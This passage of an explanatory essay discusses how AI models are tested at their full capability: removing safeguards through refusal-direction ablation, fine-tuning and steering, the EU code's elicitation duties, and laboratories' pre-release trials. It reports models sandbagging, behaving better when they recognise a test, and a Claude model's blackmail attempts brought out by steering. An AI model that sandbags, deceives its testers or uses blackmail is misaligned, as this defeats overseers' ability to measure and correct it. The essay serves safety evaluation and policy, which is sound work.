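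Anthropic already sells access in roughly this way. The system card it published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as two forms of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic has lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted partners can use. This addresses the main complaint of the security testers who buy altered models, at least for those Anthropic accepts as partners.

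The check has to run on a computer that the user does not control, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the check out. Wybitul suggests building the classifier into the model by training a small module to hold the specialist knowledge and a gate that opens when the model needs that knowledge. The proposal is still theoretical for large language models. If the weights are public, a user could presumably force the gate open by changing the model's internal vectors, much as ablation removes a refusal. A developer might instead delete the module before release, but that would protect the public copy only if the knowledge had stayed inside the module.

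Even after a model's weights are public, companies that run altered models could verify their customers, and researchers can give only verified users access to harmful transcripts and to models altered for an experiment. These measures help little when anyone can repeat the alteration on a public model, but they help more when the harmful data took skill or money to produce.

### Elicitation as a duty

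A developer who tests a model only as it normally behaves, without these tools, may greatly underestimate what someone else could get it to do. The UK's AI Security Institute makes this argument in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* and calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. The risk from publishing elicitation methods therefore has to be weighed against the risk that developers and governments will base decisions on scores that are too low.

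The EU's code turns this argument into a commitment. The European Commission's text defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities and tendencies, so that testers can measure the full range that people could probably reach. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, and must minimise the risk of missing an ability or of a model deceiving its testers, for example by sandbagging. The text lists fine-tuning, prompt engineering, extra computing time and access to tools as examples, but not activation steering or ablation.

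Another requirement probably covers them anyway. Signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. If the weights will be public, those people can ablate the refusal direction and fine-tune the model, so its developer has to test both. Likely attackers can only prompt a model whose weights stay private, unless they steal the weights.

Whether a model passes a safety test can depend heavily on whether its weights will be public. The best circuit-broken model that Che and colleagues tested scored close to chance on hazardous biology under attacks through its inputs, but reached 66% after tampering. If the limit for acceptable risk were 40%, this model would pass as a private service but fail as a public download. A developer who tested only input attacks before releasing the weights would miss the ability that tampering can recover.

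The duty does not require auditors to prefer interpretability tools to simpler ones. Prefilling and worked examples often recovered as much as the white-box methods, and fine-tuning was usually the strongest attack on unlearned models. An auditor should use the simple methods first, then add white-box tools where a model may be hiding something from its testers.

Signatories must also give evaluators the access they need. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, this includes, where appropriate, the model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that has not been trained to refuse. For most tests, 20 business days is a suitable period. Teams should also have the resources to find refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is no more dangerous than one already judged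 acceptable, or the company searches early and finds nobody qualified.

After release, signatories must continue to give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and the one with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought. This requirement doesn't cover internal activations, so outside researchers might be able to ask a closed model unrestricted questions but not use the logit lens, a probe or any other white-box tool on it. Evaluators of open-weight models can use every tool without permission, but only after the release, when their findings come too late to stop it.

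The code also lets companies show that their tests are reproducible without publishing details that would help an attacker. They can give the data, computer code and elicitation techniques securely to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the rules, so that regulators can repeat the tests. The code provides no equivalent channel for academic researchers, but they could make similar arrangements with a government institute.

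It is less clear how far these duties reach. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and other companies have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. The European Commission's list of signatories does not include Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta, so several important developers of open-weight models have made no commitment under the code, though they can comply with the AI Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting access to a model or ordering a recall. A recall can stop a company from offering a model but can't remove the copies people have already made.

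### How laboratories use these tools before release

Developers had begun testing models without safeguards before the code took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one such trial at Anthropic. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group used basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. In July 2025, the institute listed no comparable trial from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu.

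This comes closer to measuring a usable ability than a refusal rate or a multiple-choice score does, because it measures how much the model helps a person with a long task. It still measures a written plan, and a good plan is much easier to produce than a weapon. The groups were also small, with 8 to 10 people in each. If individual scores have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the difference between two groups of nine is

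s × √(1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.47s.

A 95% interval would extend about 1.0s either way. The trial could therefore detect a large benefit from the model but might easily miss a moderate one.

Anthropic has since made such tests routine. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tested several versions without safeguards during training, as well as versions with normal safety training and the final candidate. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of automated influence campaigns that included a helpful-only version. A developer has little need for ablation in these tests because it can train a version that never learned to refuse, which avoids any damage from removing a direction. But such a version may still sandbag, and it may contain knowledge that unlearning has hidden from ordinary questions.

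Anthropic uses interpretability tools mainly to look for hidden intentions. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports experiments with activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's internal vectors. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic went further and changed the vectors. That model's system card has sections on measuring whether the model recognises a test without mentioning it, and on inhibiting the internal representations involved. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* considers this combination perhaps the card's most innovative part.

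The intervention is used because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. If suppressing that recognition makes it behave worse, the original test result was too favourable. Anthropic used the same method to bring out the blackmail attempts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Korznikov and colleagues found that even random steering vectors can cause harmful behaviour, so a developer should repeat any such test with random vectors of similar strength before attributing the change to the model's awareness of the test.

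Developers can also use steering to hide an ability. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes Anthropic's plan to limit how much Fable 5 would help users develop frontier AI models. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic intended to alter prompts or apply steering vectors without telling the user. It dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after strong criticism, and Fable 5 now visibly hands such requests to a weaker model. Under the original plan, an outside evaluator could have recorded a low score without knowing that the developer had caused it. The obvious remedy is to give evaluators access to a version with fewer safeguards, but for a closed model the developer must agree to this.

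Government institutes can add a check that doesn't depend on the developer's own account. British and American testers compared Kimi K3 with US models whose safeguards they had switched off, which measured ability more fairly than comparing refusals would have. When a model's weights are open, an institute can run such tests on release day without permission. It can't patch the model, but it can warn software companies and other likely targets about what attackers will soon be able to do. The warning is most useful if it is based on tests of the model after ablation and fine-tuning, since attackers will have access to the altered versions too.
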